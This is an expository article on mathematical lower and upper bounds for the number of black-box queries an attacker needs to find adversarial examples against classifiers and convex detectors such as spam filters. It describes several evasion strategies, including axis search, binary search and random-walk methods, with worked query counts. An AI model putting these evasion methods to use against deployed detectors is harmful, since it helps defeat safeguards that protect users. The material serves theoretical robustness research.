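# Lower bounds on the number of queries needed to find adversarial examples

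## What is counted, and how a lower bound is proved

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs by the kind of object they show. An adversarial example is an input that the classifier gets wrong even though it is very close to one the classifier gets right. A classifier that is accurate on ordinary inputs can still have adversarial examples. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, counts stop signs that vision systems misread as speed limit signs among the well-known cases.

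An attacker with a copy of the classifier can search it for adversarial examples directly, but many attackers can only submit inputs to a company's server and read the answers. A query is one such input together with its answer, and q stands for the number of queries. A lower bound is a proof that no attacker can succeed with fewer than a stated number of queries. An upper bound is a proof that a stated number is enough, usually by giving an attack that works. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, first posed the problem for spam filters, asking how many test messages a spammer needs to find the smallest change that gets a message through. They regarded a family of filters as open to attack if this number grows polynomially, meaning no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

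Experiments cannot supply a lower bound, because a lower bound has to hold for every attack, including those nobody has found yet. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) reports that earlier methods needed on the order of millions of queries to make a classifier for ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs, return a wrong class chosen by the attacker. The paper introduces a better attack that needed a median of 11,550 queries, though the classifiers had not become weaker.

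### Inputs, distances and answers

In these theorems, an input is a list of d numbers, and d is its dimension. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has dimension 3,072, because each pixel has three numbers. The perturbation budget, ρ, is the largest distance the attacker may move an input, and a norm is a rule for measuring that distance. If the attacker changes every coordinate of the image by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, the distance is 0.01 in the ℓ∞ norm, which takes the largest single change. In the ℓ2 norm, the ordinary straight-line distance, it is 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.55. In the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, it is 30.72. A budget therefore means little without its norm, and the three distances grow further apart as the dimension increases.

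The perturbation budget is meant to keep the true class from changing, as Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*. Some definitions compare the classifier's answer at the perturbed input with the true class of the original input, while others compare it with the true class of the perturbed input. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020) note in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* that under the first definition even a perfect classifier can count as vulnerable, because some inputs lie within the budget of a real border between classes. The two definitions agree whenever the budget is too small to carry an input across such a border.

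A lower bound depends on what the attacker can see as well as on the distance. With white-box access, the attacker knows the whole classifier, including its weights (the numbers set by training). With score access, used in "score-based" attacks, each query returns the classifier's numerical confidence for the classes. With label access, used in "decision-based" attacks, each query returns only the predicted class. The highest score reveals the label, so an attacker with scores can do everything that an attacker with labels can. A lower bound proved for score access therefore also holds for label access, but a bound proved for label access may fail if the classifier returns scores.

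In practice, the number of queries an attack uses can depend heavily on what each query returns. Ilyas and colleagues attacked one ImageNet network with three levels of access and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. The median was 11,550 queries when the attack saw all the scores, 49,624 when it saw only the top class and its score, and about 2.7 million when it saw only the top label. The label-only attack succeeded 90 percent of the time, compared with 99.2 percent for the attack with all the scores. It needed so many queries because it had to estimate a substitute for the score by adding random noise to the image many times and checking how often the network still returned the target label. These figures describe particular attacks, so they don't show how many queries the best possible attack would need.

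### Queries are the only cost

Query lower bounds do not count computing time. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) let the attacker compute for as long as she likes between queries and choose each query adaptively, based on the earlier answers. She knows the distribution of the data, the true class of every input and the learning algorithm that produced the classifier. The only things she doesn't know are the training sample and any random choices the algorithm made.

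The theorem depends on the attacker not knowing the training sample. If she had the sample, and the algorithm used no randomness, she could rerun the training to get an exact copy of the classifier and find all its errors without any queries. More generally, for any fixed classifier there is an attacker who needs no queries because she already has a working adversarial example written down. So a lower bound such as "at least 5,000 queries" has to be about a collection of classifiers rather than a single network, and as far as the attacker knows, any classifier in the collection might be the real one.

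Computational hardness is a different kind of obstacle, in which the attacker has all the information she needs but cannot process it in a reasonable time. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) describes classifiers that have adversarial examples, but attackers with limited computing power are much less likely to find them than attackers with unlimited power. It also proves a partial converse, that if such a gap exists for inputs that one can sample efficiently, one can efficiently generate logical formulas that almost always have a solution which no efficient algorithm can find. This protection therefore depends on some problem being hard for computers. The defender can face the same obstacle. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) describes tasks in which the training data contain enough information to identify a robust classifier,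 but no efficient algorithm of a certain broad type can learn one.

Proving a query lower bound requires no assumption that any problem is computationally hard. The bound is also a lower bound on running time, since every query takes at least one step. But it no longer holds if the weights leak, whereas a computational barrier can in principle still hold after a leak.

### What the attacker has to deliver

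Four choices in the definition of success can change the number, sometimes from a handful of queries to infinitely many.

Definitions differ in whether the attacker has a single input to attack or a whole distribution of them. Ilyas and colleagues start from a given photograph and count the queries for that photograph. In the definition of Głuch and Urbanke, the attacker first makes all her queries and then commits to a rule that moves every possible input by at most the perturbation budget. The rule succeeds if it causes at least half the error that the best white-box attack would cause. If a white-box attacker could fool the classifier on 40 percent of inputs, the rule must fool it on at least 20 percent. The same queries serve all later inputs, much as when an attacker trains a surrogate (a model of her own to attack in place of the target) and then stops querying. Głuch and Urbanke accept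 that it is also valid to ask how many queries are needed to attack one given input, but that is a separate question, and a bound for one does not automatically apply to the other.

The number of queries needed also depends on whether the attacker can use any error within the budget or must find roughly the nearest one. Spammers want to change a message as little as possible, and *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) asks for an error whose size is within a factor 1 + ε of the minimum. Suppose a spammer can change a message along only one line, and knows that a change of size 16 evades the filter and that every change up to size 1 fails. If any change up to size 16 is acceptable, he needs no queries, because he already knows one that works. If he wants to be within 10 percent of the smallest change that works, binary search on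 a logarithmic scale takes ⌈log₂(log₂ 16 / log₂ 1.1)⌉ = 5 queries.

Lower bounds also differ in how often they let the attacker fail. Ashtiani and colleagues define a "perfect" adversary, who receives a list of inputs and must find an adversarial example for every input that has one. Głuch and Urbanke are more lenient. They ask for only half the white-box error and let the attacker fail on 1 percent of training samples. A lower bound against perfect adversaries is the weaker result, because an attacker might still fool the classifier on nine inputs out of ten with very few queries.

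The last choice is where the classifier comes from. Nelson and colleagues fix a classifier from a family that the attacker knows, and the attack has to work on every member of the family. A lower bound in this setting is a worst-case bound, meaning that for every attacker, the family contains at least one classifier, which may be a very odd one, on which q queries are not enough. In an average-case bound, the classifier is drawn at random from a distribution that the attacker knows, as when the training sample is random, and the bound limits how often she succeeds over the draw. This is a stronger result, since an attacker who fails on average must fail on some particular classifier. Yao's minimax principle extends this argument to attackers who make random choices, because such an attacker is a mixture of deterministic ones, and if none of those does well on average, the mixture can't either.

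### Counting bits

One way to prove a lower bound is to compare the information the attacker needs with the information the answers can provide. Suppose that the classifier has one of 1,024 equally likely decision boundaries (borders where the predicted class changes), and that the attacker has to find out which. With two classes and label access, each query has two possible answers, so q queries can produce at most 2^q different records of answers. The attacker's conclusion can depend only on the record. Nine queries allow at most 512 records, so at least half of the boundaries could never be the attacker's conclusion, and the attacker therefore needs at least ten queries.

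The same bound holds for adaptive queries. Głuch and Urbanke represent an attack as a tree, with a query at each fork and a finished perturbation rule at each leaf. An adaptive attacker can put different queries on different branches, but a tree that is q forks deep still has at most 2^q leaves. The bound is exact for 1,024 thresholds along a line, because the attacker can halve the remaining range with each query.

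When the possibilities are not equally likely, entropy replaces this count. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and identifying the true possibility takes at least that many yes/no questions on average. For 1,024 equally likely boundaries, the entropy is 10 bits. If one boundary has probability one half and the other 1,023 share the rest equally, it falls to about 6 bits, because half the time a single question about the most likely boundary is enough.

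Mutual information is the average amount by which an answer reduces uncertainty. A question that splits the possibilities evenly yields one bit. The question "is it boundary number 17?" yields only about 0.011 bits, because the answer is almost certainly no. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) applies this idea to attacks on language models, dividing the bits the attacker needs by the bits each reply leaks.

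Two things weaken bounds of this type. The first is that an answer can carry more than one bit. With 1,000 possible labels it can carry almost 10, and the bound drops from ten queries to two. A score with many digits can lower it to one. The second is that an attacker seldom needs to know the entire boundary. If a single perturbation fools 64 of the 1,024 classifiers, and none fools more, then 2^q leaves cover at most 64 × 2^q classifiers, so the bound is four queries instead of ten. An attacker who only has to succeed half the time needs at least three. The general entropy theorem of Głuch and Urbanke has this form.

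### Classifiers that fit the same answers

The other method is to construct two classifiers that fit every answer the attacker has received so far but have no successful attack in common. Any attack she then submits fails against at least one of them, and she cannot know which one she faces.

Suppose each input is one number, the brightness of a picture between 0 and 1, and the true class changes from dark to bright at 0.50. Classifier A switches at 0.48, so its error region, the set of inputs on which it is wrong, runs from 0.48 to 0.50. Classifier B switches at 0.52 and is wrong from 0.50 to 0.52. An attacker starts at 0.47, which both classify correctly, with a budget of 0.05, so both error regions are within reach. She queries 0.30, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.90, and both classifiers return dark, dark, bright, bright. She therefore cannot tell which classifier she faces, and any point she chooses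 can fool only one of them, because their error regions lie on opposite sides of 0.50. More queries outside the gap between 0.48 and 0.52 would not help, since both classifiers give the same answers there.

A single query at 0.49 would distinguish these two classifiers, so the pair proves only that the attacker needs at least one query. Proving a larger bound requires a larger family of classifiers. According to Nelson and colleagues, the attacker needs one output that works against every classifier consistent with the answers so far, but she does not have to narrow the family to one classifier. The proof therefore has to show that, for a long run of queries, the answers can leave a set of classifiers that no one output works against.

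Lowd and Meek give a small example that can require very many queries. A filter examines n yes/no features of a message and blocks every combination except two. The spammer already has one of the two, and the other is the one he would prefer to send. Each query that comes back as spam rules out only one candidate, so he can succeed only by "a lucky guess or an exponential brute-force search". With 20 features there can be about a million candidates. Bit counting gives a lower bound of only 20 queries for the same filter, because it assumes that each answer provides a full bit of information, when nearly all the answers are predictable. Even a 50% chance of success would take about half a million queries.

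Ashtiani and colleagues give an extreme example, using classifiers on the plane that return 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else. A certifier tries to measure how often a classifier can be fooled by querying it. Whatever points the certifier queries, the special point can be somewhere else, so no finite number of queries is enough. No finite number would be enough for a perfect adversary either. Nobody expects a trained network to look like this, and a worst-case bound is relevant in practice only to the extent that the classifiers used to prove it are realistic.

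A probabilistic argument depends less on a single contrived classifier. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers an evaluator testing a model whose behaviour depends on a hidden condition, which each query meets with a small probability ε. The chance that any of m queries meets the condition is at most mε, or one in ten for 100 queries and ε = 1/1,000. If none does, the evaluator sees the same answers whether or not the model has the hidden behaviour. Yao's principle then turns this into a worst-case bound.

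The consistent-classifiers argument also works better than bit counting when the attacker has access to scores. If both classifiers return the same scores at every point the attacker queries, the number of digits in each score doesn't matter. Two smooth classifiers can do this only if they differ in a region that contains none of the queried points.

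## A smooth classifier with one small hidden region of error

In the simplest family of classifiers whose errors are hard for an attacker with score access to find, each classifier is right everywhere near an input x except in one small region, whose position varies between classifiers. A smaller region is harder to find, and its size depends on how quickly the scores can change.

### How quickly the margin can fall

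The margin at an input is the score of the correct class minus the best score of any other class. Here γ is the margin at x, the input under attack. The classifier is right wherever the margin is positive, and an adversarial example is a point within the budget where the margin has fallen to zero or below. (A tie counts as an error, which makes the arithmetic simpler.)

A function m is L-Lipschitz if its value never changes by more than L times the distance moved:

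|m(z) − m(z′)| ≤ L‖z − z′‖ for all inputs z and z′.

If the margin γ at x is 0.2 and L is 2, a move of 0.05 lowers the margin by at most 0.1, so the attacker has to move at least 0.1 to reach an error. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) proves that, in general, no adversarial example is closer to x than γ/L, a distance called the certified radius. No attacker can find an adversarial example within this radius, even with white-box access and unlimited queries.

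Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the margin. Many papers instead use the constant of the whole list of scores, and the radius must then be divided by an extra factor because the winning score can fall while the runner-up rises. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) uses a factor of √2 in the ℓ2 norm, and its formula gives a factor of 2 in the ℓ∞ norm. A large margin does not guarantee a large radius unless L is also known, as the paper's comparison of two networks on one image from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32 by 32 colour photographs, shows. ResNet-56, an ordinary network, has a margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin drops to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, so its L is at least 146. The other network, designed so that its scores are 1-Lipschitz, has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34.

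Multiplying the constants of the network's layers takes the least computation of any way to bound L, but the result is usually far too large, which makes the certified radius too small. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes a method that computes a separate constant for the margin over each competing class. An estimate of L that is too low is worse, because the certified radius can then contain adversarial examples. Brau and colleagues describe a certification program with exploitable flaws of this general kind, whose computed guarantee did not match the mathematical one. In one demonstration, it certified 98.42 percent of the test images in MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, at a radius of 1.58, although there were adversarial examples within that distance.

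*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) shows that the Lipschitz property alone cannot guarantee a radius larger than γ/L, because some function with that property has an error right at that distance.

### Counting the hiding places

The hidden error can be built directly. Choose a point c and let the margin near x be

m(z) = min(γ, L‖z − c‖).

The margin m equals γ everywhere except in a dip of radius r = γ/L around c, where it rises from zero at c with slope L in every direction. No dip from γ to zero can be narrower, since steeper sides would break the Lipschitz condition. With two classes, the classifier can return m/2 for the correct class and −m/2 for the other, so the scores give no information beyond the margin.

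To count the places the dip could occupy, suppose that the whole dip must lie within the budget, so its centre c is at most ρ − r from x. The centre must also be at least r from x, because the attacker knows that the margin at x is γ. The possible dips must not overlap, so their centres must be at least 2r apart.

Now add centres one at a time until there is no room for another. At that point every permitted position is less than 2r from some centre, since otherwise it could have been added to the list. The balls of radius 2r around the N centres therefore cover the whole permitted region. In any norm, the volume of a ball in d dimensions is proportional to the d-th power of its radius, so

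N(2r)^d ≥ (ρ − r)^d − r^d.

Dividing by (2r)^d and putting γ/L back in place of r gives

N ≥ ((ρL/γ − 1)/2)^d − (1/2)^d.

The last term is never more than one half and can be ignored. (If the first term is a whole number, it makes no difference at all, because N is a whole number too.)

When ρL/γ = 5, the budget is five times the certified radius and the formula gives 2^d places. That is 1,024 places in 10 dimensions. For a 32 by 32 colour image, with 3,072 dimensions, it is 2^3072, a number with 925 digits. Other ratios give these minimum counts:

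| ρL/γ | Places, d = 10 | Places, d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 | about 10^65 |
| 4 | 58 | about 9 × 10^540 |
| 5 | 1,024 | about 6 × 10^924 |
| 9 | 1,048,576 | about 3 × 10^1,849 |

Increasing the margin γ while L and ρ stay the same increases the certified radius, so the nearest possible error is further away. But it also widens the dip around any error that does exist, which leaves fewer places to hide one. In 10 dimensions, raising the margin enough to bring the ratio from 9 down to 5 cuts the number of places from about a million to about a thousand.

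The calculation treats every point within the budget as a valid input. But pixel values are bounded, so for an image with many black or white pixels, some of these points lie outside the valid range and the count can be lower.

### What a failed query reveals

Suppose the classifier's designer picks one of the N places uniformly at random. The attacker knows x, γ, L and all N places, but not which one the designer picked.

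A query outside the dip returns a margin of γ, wherever the dip is. If the query falls in one of the other places on the list, it rules out that place but doesn't help the attacker choose among the rest. Choosing queries adaptively doesn't help her either, because every failed query returns the same answer. She could fix the whole sequence in advance and follow it until a query succeeds.

Each query lies in at most one of the places, because the places do not overlap. So q queries can check at most q places, and the point she finally submits can check one more. Her chance of success is therefore at most

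(q + 1)/N.

By Yao's principle, the same limit applies to an attacker who chooses her queries at random. With 1,024 places, 100 queries give her a just under 10 percent chance of success, and she needs at least 511 for an even chance. For the image with 2^3072 places, an even chance takes about 2^3071 queries. A billion queries a second for a billion years would total about 3 × 10^25 and give her less than a 1 in 10^899 chance of success.

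Bit counting would give a bound of at most 10 queries for the same 1,024 places. The bound of 511 is much higher because the attacker can predict nearly every answer, as with Lowd and Meek's spam filter.

The argument favors the attacker by counting any query inside the dip as a success, although the margin there is positive everywhere except at c. She could use the margin to work out how far away c is, and would need only a few more queries to locate it. With label access, she would not notice that she had entered the dip, since the predicted class is the same on its sloping sides as outside. If c could be anywhere in the permitted region, instead of at one of the listed places, she would be looking for a single point, as in the example of Ashtiani and colleagues.

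### Budgets close to the certified radius

If ρ is smaller than γ/L, no adversarial example exists. The packing formula is useful only once ρ exceeds 3γ/L. Below that, the first term is less than one, so the formula does not rule out an attack that needs no queries.

The gap between γ/L and 3γ/L comes mostly from the counting method, which has to work for every norm and requires the whole dip to fit within the budget, although only the error has to. In the ℓ∞ norm the budget is a cube, and when ρ is exactly γ/L the designer can put c at any of its 2^d corners. The corners are 2γ/L apart, so the dips do not overlap, even though they extend outside the cube. The number of hiding places therefore jumps from zero to 2^d as soon as an error becomes possible.

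In the ℓ2 norm, the number of possible places for the dip rises more gradually. At ρ = γ/L, only two non-overlapping dips fit, on opposite sides of x. At ρ = √2 γ/L, the designer can use one point in each direction along each axis, which gives 2d places, or 6,144 for the small colour image. With a budget only slightly larger than the certified radius, the attacker's search may therefore be manageable in one norm and infeasible in another.

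The general formula also undercounts when the budget is larger. In the ℓ∞ norm the dips are cubes too, and cubes fill space without gaps. When the budget is five times the certified radius, five dips fit side by side along each axis, for 5^d in total. Leaving out the one centred on x gives 9,765,624 places in 10 dimensions, compared with the 1,024 that the formula guarantees.

### The same problem in global optimisation

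Looking for the lowest margin within a budget is a global optimisation problem, which means finding the smallest value of a function over a whole region. Mathematicians proved the corresponding lower bound long before anyone studied adversarial examples, and Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin developed much of the theory behind it. *Information-Based Complexity of Convex Programming* (Nemirovski, 1994) defines a method as any set of rules for choosing the next point from the earlier answers, and measures its complexity by the number of answers it uses. The rules can be arbitrary functions, so computing time is not counted, as is also the case for the attacker of Głuch and Urbanke.

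Nesterov (2012), in *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization*, gives the classical bound for functions on a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, where the function is L-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm. A method that always finds a point whose value is within ε of the minimum needs at least

(L/2ε)^d

function values. With L = 2, ε = 0.1 and d = 10, that is 10 billion.

The proof uses what Nesterov calls a resisting oracle, which answers the method's queries without fixing a function in advance. The proof divides the cube into p^d smaller cubes, and the oracle returns 0 for every query. If the method stops after fewer than p^d queries, at least one small cube contains no queried point. A function with a dip of depth L/2p in that cube agrees with all the oracle's answers. Since the method has received no value below 0, its error can be as large as L/2p.

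The hidden error in a classifier uses the same construction. An ℓ∞ budget of ρ gives a cube with sides of length 2ρ, and stretching the unit cube to that size turns L into 2ρL. The dip's depth γ replaces ε, so the classical bound becomes (ρL/γ)^d. For a ratio of 5 this is 5^d, which matches the count of cubes except for the one around x. Nesterov constructs a bad function for each method after the method has stopped. Placing the dip at random instead gives a single distribution that is hard for every attacker.

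A uniform grid nearly achieves the classical bound, so no one can improve the bound by much. Random guessing also comes close. The analysis in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) implies that random points come within ε of every position in a region of diameter D after about (D/ε)^d draws, times a much smaller factor. In this worst case, no search does much better than trying points all over the region. In the textbook chapter *Nonlinear Optimization*, Nesterov calls the guarantee "very pessimistic" and moves on to methods that search only locally.

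### The scores give no direction

The proof depends on the scores being flat outside the dip. Lipschitz continuity allows this but does not require it, and the number of queries needed changes greatly if the scores slope towards the error.

Suppose that the error is still at c but the margin falls steadily all the way from x, so that m(z) = k‖z − c‖ in the ℓ2 norm, and the attacker knows the slope k. She queries x and then one point a distance t along each axis. If cᵢ is the i-th coordinate of c measured from x, the i-th of these queries satisfies

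m(x + teᵢ)² − m(x)² = k²(t² − 2tcᵢ),

where eᵢ is a step of length 1 along that axis. Everything in the equation except cᵢ is known, so each query gives her one coordinate of the error. For the small colour image she needs 3,073 queries instead of about 2^3071. The classifier has the same margin at x and can have its error in the same place, and its margin is no steeper than before.

Nemirovski's notes contain a one-dimensional example of the same effect. A convex function's graph curves only upwards, so the slope at any point shows which side the minimum is on, and each query at the midpoint halves the remaining interval. If the function's values lie between 0 and V, this method finds a point whose value is within ε of the minimum after ⌈log₂(V/ε)⌉ queries, or 10 when V/ε is 1,024.

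Seeing gradients as well as values does not help an attacker on the flat part, because the gradient, which gives the direction and steepness of the slope, is zero there regardless of where the dip is. Danilova, Dvurechensky and colleagues (2020), in *Recent Theoretical Advances in Non-Convex Optimization*, note that the exponential bound still holds when the method receives derivatives as well as values. *Greedy Adversarial Equilibrium* (2020) proves a bound of this type for randomised methods that also see second derivatives, using a smooth bump in place of a dip with a sharp edge. An attacker could therefore receive the exact gradient at every point she queries and still learn nothing about where the error is, unless she queries a point inside the dip or inspects the classifier's weights.

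Danilova and colleagues conclude that searches like this are practically impossible in high dimensions without further assumptions about the function. For a trained network, the key assumption is that its scores slope towards its errors. This held for the ResNet-56 that Brau and colleagues plotted, whose margin fell to zero along the direction of its gradient. A designer who wanted a classifier without this slope would have to build it deliberately, for instance by using a secret key to choose where the errors go.

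## Detectors with a convex alarm region

If a detector's alarm region (the set of inputs it flags) is convex, then whenever the detector flags two inputs, it also flags every input on the straight line between them. The region therefore has no holes or dents, and a few queries can settle the label of a large part of the input space. In *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) asked how many queries an attacker needs to evade the detector if she knows that the region is convex but not where its border is. They worked with the ℓ1 norm, and a longer follow-up paper covers other norms. With 784 features, an attacker can get within 10 percent of the smallest ℓ1 change in fewer than 8,000 queries, but getting within a factor of two of the smallest ℓ2 change can take more than 10^48.

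### The detector and the attacker's goal

The simplest example is a linear spam filter, which adds up weighted features of a message and flags the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Its alarm region is everything on one side of a flat border. The region is still convex if the filter flags a message only when several such totals all exceed their thresholds. A detector that flags everything within a fixed distance of a known attack has a ball as its alarm region. In anomaly detectors, the unflagged set is often the convex one. Some fit a sphere around normal network traffic and flag whatever falls outside it.

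The attacker has label access. She wants to send an input x, but the detector flags it. She already has another input that gets through. An input's distance from x measures how much she gives up by sending it instead, with a weight on each feature if some are harder to give up than others. For example, a spammer would rather change an adjective than remove the link to his shop.

Let C₂ be the cost of the unflagged input she already has, and let C₁ be a cost up to which she knows that the detector flags everything. The smallest cost that evades the detector lies somewhere between the two. Her task is to find an unflagged input that costs at most 1 + ε times this minimum, so ε = 1 means at most twice the minimum. If C₂/C₁ is no more than 1 + ε, the input she has is already good enough. Otherwise, the spammer's binary search along a single line takes

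L = ⌈log₂(log₂(C₂/C₁) / log₂(1 + ε))⌉

queries, which came to 5 for his values of C₂/C₁ = 16 and ε = 0.1. With hundreds of features, there are infinitely many lines to choose from.

### Searching along the axes

In the ℓ1 norm, the attacker needs only 2d of those lines. The inputs within distance C of the original form a solid with 2d corners, which is an octahedron in three dimensions. At each corner, one feature has moved up or down by C and the others have not changed.

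The attacker queries the corners of the solid. If the detector flags all of them, it must also flag everything inside, because the alarm region is convex. C is then a new lower bound on the minimum cost. If the detector fails to flag a corner, C is a new upper bound, and she has an input that achieves it. She then repeats the test at the geometric mean of her two bounds. After L rounds, the bounds are within a factor of 1 + ε of each other.

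This takes at most 2dL queries, which is 2 × 784 × 5 = 7,840 for the spammer's values of C₂/C₁ and ε and d = 784, the number of pixels in a 28 by 28 greyscale image. She will often need fewer, because when one corner gets through, she can end the round and discard every direction that the detector flagged at that cost. Nothing closer to x along those directions can get through either.

Nelson and colleagues also give a mixed strategy for when ε is small. The attacker takes about √L steps of binary search along one direction, then tests all the other directions at the highest cost the detector has flagged so far. If it flags them all, she has completed √L rounds at once. If one gets through, she can discard at least the direction she started with. The total is at most

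L + (2⌈√L⌉ + 1) × 2d

queries. For 1 percent accuracy L is 9, and the guarantee improves from 14,112 queries to 10,985. At 10 percent accuracy the simple search has the better guarantee.

No method can do much better. For any convex cost, which includes every norm in this section, the attacker needs at least d queries or L queries in the worst case, whichever is larger. The proof that she needs d queries uses a consistent-classifiers argument. Suppose she has made fewer than d queries, and the detector flagged exactly those that cost less than C₂. One detector that fits these answers flags every input that costs less than C₂, so its minimum evasion cost is C₂. But fewer than d points, together with x, lie in a flat slice of the space, just as two points and x lie in a plane in three dimensions. The answers therefore also fit a second detector, whose convex alarm region contains the flagged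 queries and everything that costs up to C₁, but extends no further than it must perpendicular to the slice. Its minimum evasion cost is only C₁. Any input with a low enough cost to succeed against the second detector costs less than C₂, so the first detector flags it.

For the example with 784 features, the number of queries needed is therefore between 784 and 7,840. *Classifier Evasion*, by Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, lists closing this gap as an open problem.

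### When the unflagged set is convex

The corner test fails for a detector whose boundary is a sphere around normal traffic, because the sphere can touch a face of the ℓ1 solid without reaching any corner. The attacker has to find out whether the set of inputs that cost at most C overlaps the set of unflagged inputs. Both sets are convex, but she knows only the first and can explore the second only by querying the detector.

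Nelson and colleagues use a randomised algorithm that Dimitris Bertsimas and Santosh Vempala published in 2004. The attacker takes a random walk from her unflagged input. At each step she picks a random line through her current position and jumps to a random unflagged point on it. After about d³ steps, her position is close to a uniformly random point of the unflagged set. About d such points are enough to estimate the set's centre. If one of them has cost at most C, she has found the adversarial example she wanted. If not, she cuts the unflagged set through its centre so that the low-cost set lies entirely on one side, and discards the other side. With high probability each cut removes at least a third of the volume. After about d cuts without success, the unflagged and low-cost sets almost certainly do not overlap.

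Multiplying d³ steps by d points and d cuts gives about d⁵ queries, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For 784 features this is about 3 × 10^14 queries, which would take more than nine years at a million queries a second. No attacker would do this, but the count is polynomial, and the method works for every ℓp norm with p ≥ 1. (The ℓp norm adds up the p-th powers of the changes and takes the p-th root.) A convex unflagged set therefore lacks the exponential protection that a convex alarm region gives in the ℓ2 norm. This is because finding the nearest point inside a convex set is a standard optimisation problem with efficient solutions, but finding the nearest point outside one is generally hard.

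### Straight-line distance

Suppose again that the alarm region is convex, but that cost is now ℓ2 distance. Nelson and colleagues prove that for every ε between 0 and C₂/C₁ − 1, any method needs in the worst case at least

a^((d−2)/2) queries, where a = (1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1).

The proof again compares two detectors that give the same answers to every query. The first detector's alarm region is a ball of radius C₂ around x, so the nearest point that evades it is at distance C₂ from x. The second flags as little as it can while still giving those answers. Its alarm region is the convex hull (the smallest convex set) containing the flagged queries and the smaller ball of radius C₁ around x.

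Moving each flagged query straight outwards from x to the surface of the large ball can only enlarge the hull. Around each moved point, consider the cap of surface points within an angle φ of it, measured at x, where cos φ = 1/(1 + ε). If the caps leave some spot on the surface uncovered, then the hyperplane perpendicular to the direction of that spot, at distance C₂/(1 + ε) from x, has the entire hull on the same side as x. The second detector therefore has an unflagged input at about that distance. Any input that is near-optimal for the second detector must then be closer to x than C₂, and the first detector flags all such inputs. So no single output works against both detectors unless the caps cover the whole surface.

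Covering a sphere in high dimensions takes a very large number of caps. Each cap covers at most a fraction (sin φ)^(d−2) of the surface, and sin²φ = 1 − 1/(1 + ε)² = 1/a, so the attacker needs at least a^((d−2)/2) queries. The proof needs an upper limit on ε because the second detector has to flag the small ball of radius C₁, and it can do so only if the cut is further from x than C₁.

Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, his doctoral thesis, estimates the area of the caps more carefully and gets a somewhat higher bound. For d = 784 the two versions give:

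| ε | Largest acceptable cost | a^((d−2)/2) | Thesis version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 × minimum | about 2 × 10^297 | about 4 × 10^299 |
| 1 | 2 × minimum | about 7 × 10^48 | about 3 × 10^50 |
| 3 | 4 × minimum | about 9 × 10^10 | about 2 × 10^12 |
| 9 | 10 × minimum | about 51 | about 359 |
| 27 | 28 × minimum | 1.6 | 4.1 |

Each row assumes that C₂/C₁ is larger than 1 + ε. In the last two rows, the general lower bound of d = 784 queries is the stronger result, since it also holds for the ℓ2 norm. The simple cap formula exceeds 784 only when ε is below about 6.7.

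The bound becomes trivial at ε = 27 because 1 + ε then equals √d, with d = 784. If the detector flags all 2d axis points at distance C, it must also flag their convex hull, and the largest ball inside this hull has radius C/√d. The axis search therefore locates the minimum ℓ2 cost to within a factor of √d, and binary search adds only a small error. At ε = 30 and C₂/C₁ = 100, six rounds, or at most 9,408 queries, are enough.

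### The price of a near-minimal distance

The attacker in this theorem can evade the detector before she makes any queries, because she already has an unflagged input at distance C₂. She needs exponentially many queries to get close to the smallest possible distance. With 784 features, she can get within a factor of 31 of the minimum using fewer than 10,000 queries, but getting within a factor of two can take more than 10^48. The theorem therefore helps a defender only if the larger change would make the attack useless, for example because the true class changes or a person would notice. It also does not show how close practical attacks get to the minimum on trained networks, whose classes need not be convex.

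The same geometry applies to an attacker with a fixed perturbation budget. Suppose the designer takes a ball of radius C₂ around x, picks a direction at random, and slices off the cap in that direction with a flat cut at distance C₂/(1 + ε) from x. The attacker's budget is slightly less than C₂, so the unflagged input she has lies just outside it. A query inside the ball goes unflagged only if it lies beyond the cut, which requires its direction to be within the angle φ of the designer's. Each query has a probability of at most 1/a^((d−2)/2) of meeting this condition, and queries outside the ball are never flagged and reveal nothing. After q queries and a final submission, her chance of success is at most (q + 1)/a^((d−2)/2). This average-case bound has the same form as the one for the hidden dip, although the alarm region here has no holes.

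### Other norms

A companion theorem covers every ℓp norm with p greater than 1, as long as ε is less than 2^((p−1)/p) − 1. The attacker then needs at least α^d queries, where α is a constant greater than 1 that depends on p and ε. The limit on ε is about 0.41 in the ℓ2 norm, where the cap theorem covers a wider range, and 1 in the ℓ∞ norm. As before, the theorem assumes that the attacker's known input is not already good enough.

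The proof counts sign patterns instead of caps. Relative to x, each flagged query increases some features and decreases others, and there are 2^d possible patterns of increases and decreases. If some pattern differs from all of the queried ones in at least K features, the border can come closer to x in that direction without contradicting any answer. In the ℓ∞ norm it can come as close as (d − K)/d times C₂. To rule this out, the attacker has to query enough patterns that every other pattern is within about εd/(1 + ε) changes of one of them. The number she needs is at least

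2^(d(1 − H(ε/(1 + ε)))),

where H(t) is the entropy, in bits, of a yes/no event with probability t. For 784 features this is about 2 × 10^132 queries at ε = 0.1 and about 2 × 10^19 at ε = 0.5.

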